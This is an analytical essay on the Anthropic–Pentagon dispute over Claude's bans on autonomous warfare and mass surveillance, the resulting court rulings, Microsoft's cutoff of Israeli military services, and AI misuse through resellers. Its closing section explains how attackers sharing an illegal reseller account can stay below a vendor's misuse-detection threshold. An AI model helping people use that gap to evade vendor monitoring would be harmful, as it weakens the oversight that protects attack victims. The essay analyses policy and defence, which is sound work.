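The evidence Microsoft described was fairly thin for a company that owned the computers. Twogpedia's *Microsoft Disables Some Services for Israel Ministry of Defence* (2025) quotes Microsoft president Brad Smith telling staff that the review had found support for parts of the *Guardian*'s account. That support included information about how much Azure storage the defence ministry was using.

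Like a computing total for AI chips, a storage total doesn't show what a customer is doing, because the same amount of storage could hold phone calls or weather maps. It can help confirm a newspaper report, but it would hardly have led anyone to suspect mass surveillance. Cloud contracts also commonly restrict the host from reading customers' files, and hospitals and banks would not use a cloud without such terms. Microsoft therefore acted only after outsiders had exposed the recordings, even though they were stored on its own computers.

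Once Microsoft decided to act, though, it could disable specific cloud and AI services without anyone in Israel cooperating, because it hosted them itself, and it did so. The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites the *Guardian*'s claim that this was the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the Gaza war.

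The cut was also narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and still supplied the defence ministry with other products, some for military purposes. Human Rights Watch and other groups asked it to suspend any further business that contributed to abuses. A host that stops serving a customer's data may still be unable to destroy every copy. A customer that keeps its access for another 50 days after the *Guardian* reports on it has time to move its files to a different provider.

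### The two limits the Pentagon rejected

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over future uses of Claude. In autumn 2025, while the two were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but insisted on keeping the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start. The Pentagon had not previously treated those bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

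Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for autonomous warfare or surveillance. He thought it wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

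The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits and the military decides everything within them. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that invoking the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger.

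Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, with instructions to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Given Hegseth's January order, OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" language. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. A rival's angry memo is poor evidence of what the contract contains, and the court's order doesn't describe the layer.

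A layer of software around a model could, in principle, limit its use more reliably than Anthropic's contractual bans, because software can block a request. But if the contract permits every lawful use, the layer can enforce only the law, and software is bad at judging whether a strike is lawful. The layer's reliability would also depend heavily on who could change its settings, OpenAI or the Pentagon.

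### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A Pentagon procurement statute, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
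| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Were Anthropic's limits covered? | No, because it stated them openly | Yes, whatever its motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated | Anthropic lost its place over a contract term, not its opinions |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

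The California case depended partly on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in the memorandum supporting the designation that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, and nobody rebutted it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it. Judge Rita Lin found no reason to expect that from a company that had argued openly for its terms. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

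The D.C. Circuit started from a broader definition in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote off switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever.

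The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, so both courts may be right about their own statutes. They disagree about the government's motive. In California, Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that they were reacting to a refused contract term. The California record seems hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

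Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had meant "manipulate" to cover deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If her warning is right, a vendor that states its limits clearly takes a larger legal risk than one that has none. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

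The Washington designation stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

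### The buyer's case

The rulings don't settle whether a vendor should limit what an elected government does with its product. The government's argument is stronger than Hegseth's posts about "arrogance" made it sound.

An army plans operations around its tools and trains people to depend on them. If a new version of a model refuses a task that the old one performed, soldiers may discover this at a critical moment. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage". A Lawfare analysis found serious legal flaws in the designation but accepted that the government had reason to worry about Claude's reliability as a supplied product.

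Uncertainty about the rules can do similar damage. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed that the company did not object. But a commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions may reasonably wonder what it will do next. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to a ban if the Pentagon called them in real time, which would be unworkable for an air defence crew.

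Another question is who has the right to decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. In a statement carried by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War. In practice, too, a targeting team using products from three companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would be working under three private sets of rules of engagement on top of its own.

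A foreign buyer has even more reason to worry because it depends on both the vendor and the vendor's government, as allied users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found in June 2026. A country that wants to decide for itself when to fight may sensibly prefer a weaker model that runs on its own computers.

### The vendor's reply

Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In response to the fear of sabotage, the company says that an installed model doesn't change by itself and that the Pentagon tests every replacement before using it. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy a product it dislikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had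 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic also describes the limits as facts about its product. In the railway's terms, it had no evidence that the harm from Claude in an autonomous weapon would stay below any acceptable level L, so it declined to give an assurance for that task. This argument is good but limited. A crane maker is likewise right to say when it has never tested a crane for lifting people.

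But a lack of evidence is a stronger reason for a warning than for a ban. The Pentagon could have run its own trials and taken responsibility for the result, as buyers of weapons should. Anthropic also told the government that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that would remain even if Claude passed every test.

Much of the disagreement over the ban on autonomous weapons is about reliability, and trials could narrow it. With the ban on mass surveillance, the people at risk are not parties to the contract, and Amodei argues that the law doesn't yet protect them properly. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives them little protection. Still, what the law should permit is a political question, and an elected legislature has a better claim than Anthropic to answer it.

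None of this obliges a company to sell. The California court called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose another vendor, which would have addressed most of the Pentagon's concerns. The government's best reason for doing more than switching vendors is that a contractor might build Claude into something else the Pentagon buys. The D.C. Circuit accepted that checking every contractor's use would be slow and uncertain, and allowed a "clean break" instead. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could probably have dealt with subcontractors, and found no sign that officials had considered any milder measure.

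Anthropic's limits apply only to Claude, whatever the courts decide. Anthropic may keep Claude out of autonomous weapons by refusing to allow that use, but it can't stop the Pentagon from buying a different model for them.

### When the host doesn't know the user

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon was its customer, but a vendor that hosts its own model may never learn who its users are when a reseller sells them access.

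Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers can now cheaply combine hacking software with "capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API (application programming interface) lets other software use a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells this access without the vendor's permission.

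The vendor's safeguards, including the model's safety training and any filters around it, stay in place in this case because nobody has downloaded the model. But the vendor loses reliable information about the operators (O in the formula), which makes monitoring and suspension much less useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reseller serves 200 people through one account, and four of them are attackers who each send about as many requests as any other user. Only 2% of the account's traffic comes from attackers. If the vendor investigates an account when 10% of its requests look harmful, it would quickly notice any of the four if they had their own account, but it won't notice the shared one. If it finds out and closes the shared account, the attackers can buy access from another reseller.

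Legitimate resellers can also prevent a vendor from seeing who uses its system, but the vendor can require them by contract to identify their customers and pass on reports of misuse. With an illegal reseller, the vendor has to infer from patterns of payment and use that many unknown people are using the system under one customer's name. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would somewhat reduce honest users' privacy.

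The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on resold access and how many on open models, so the benefit of better checks is hard to estimate. Some attackers would switch to an open model. Even then, better checks could help, since Kimi K3 completed fewer steps of the simulated network attack than the leading American models did. But those attackers would then be using a model that no vendor can monitor or turn off.
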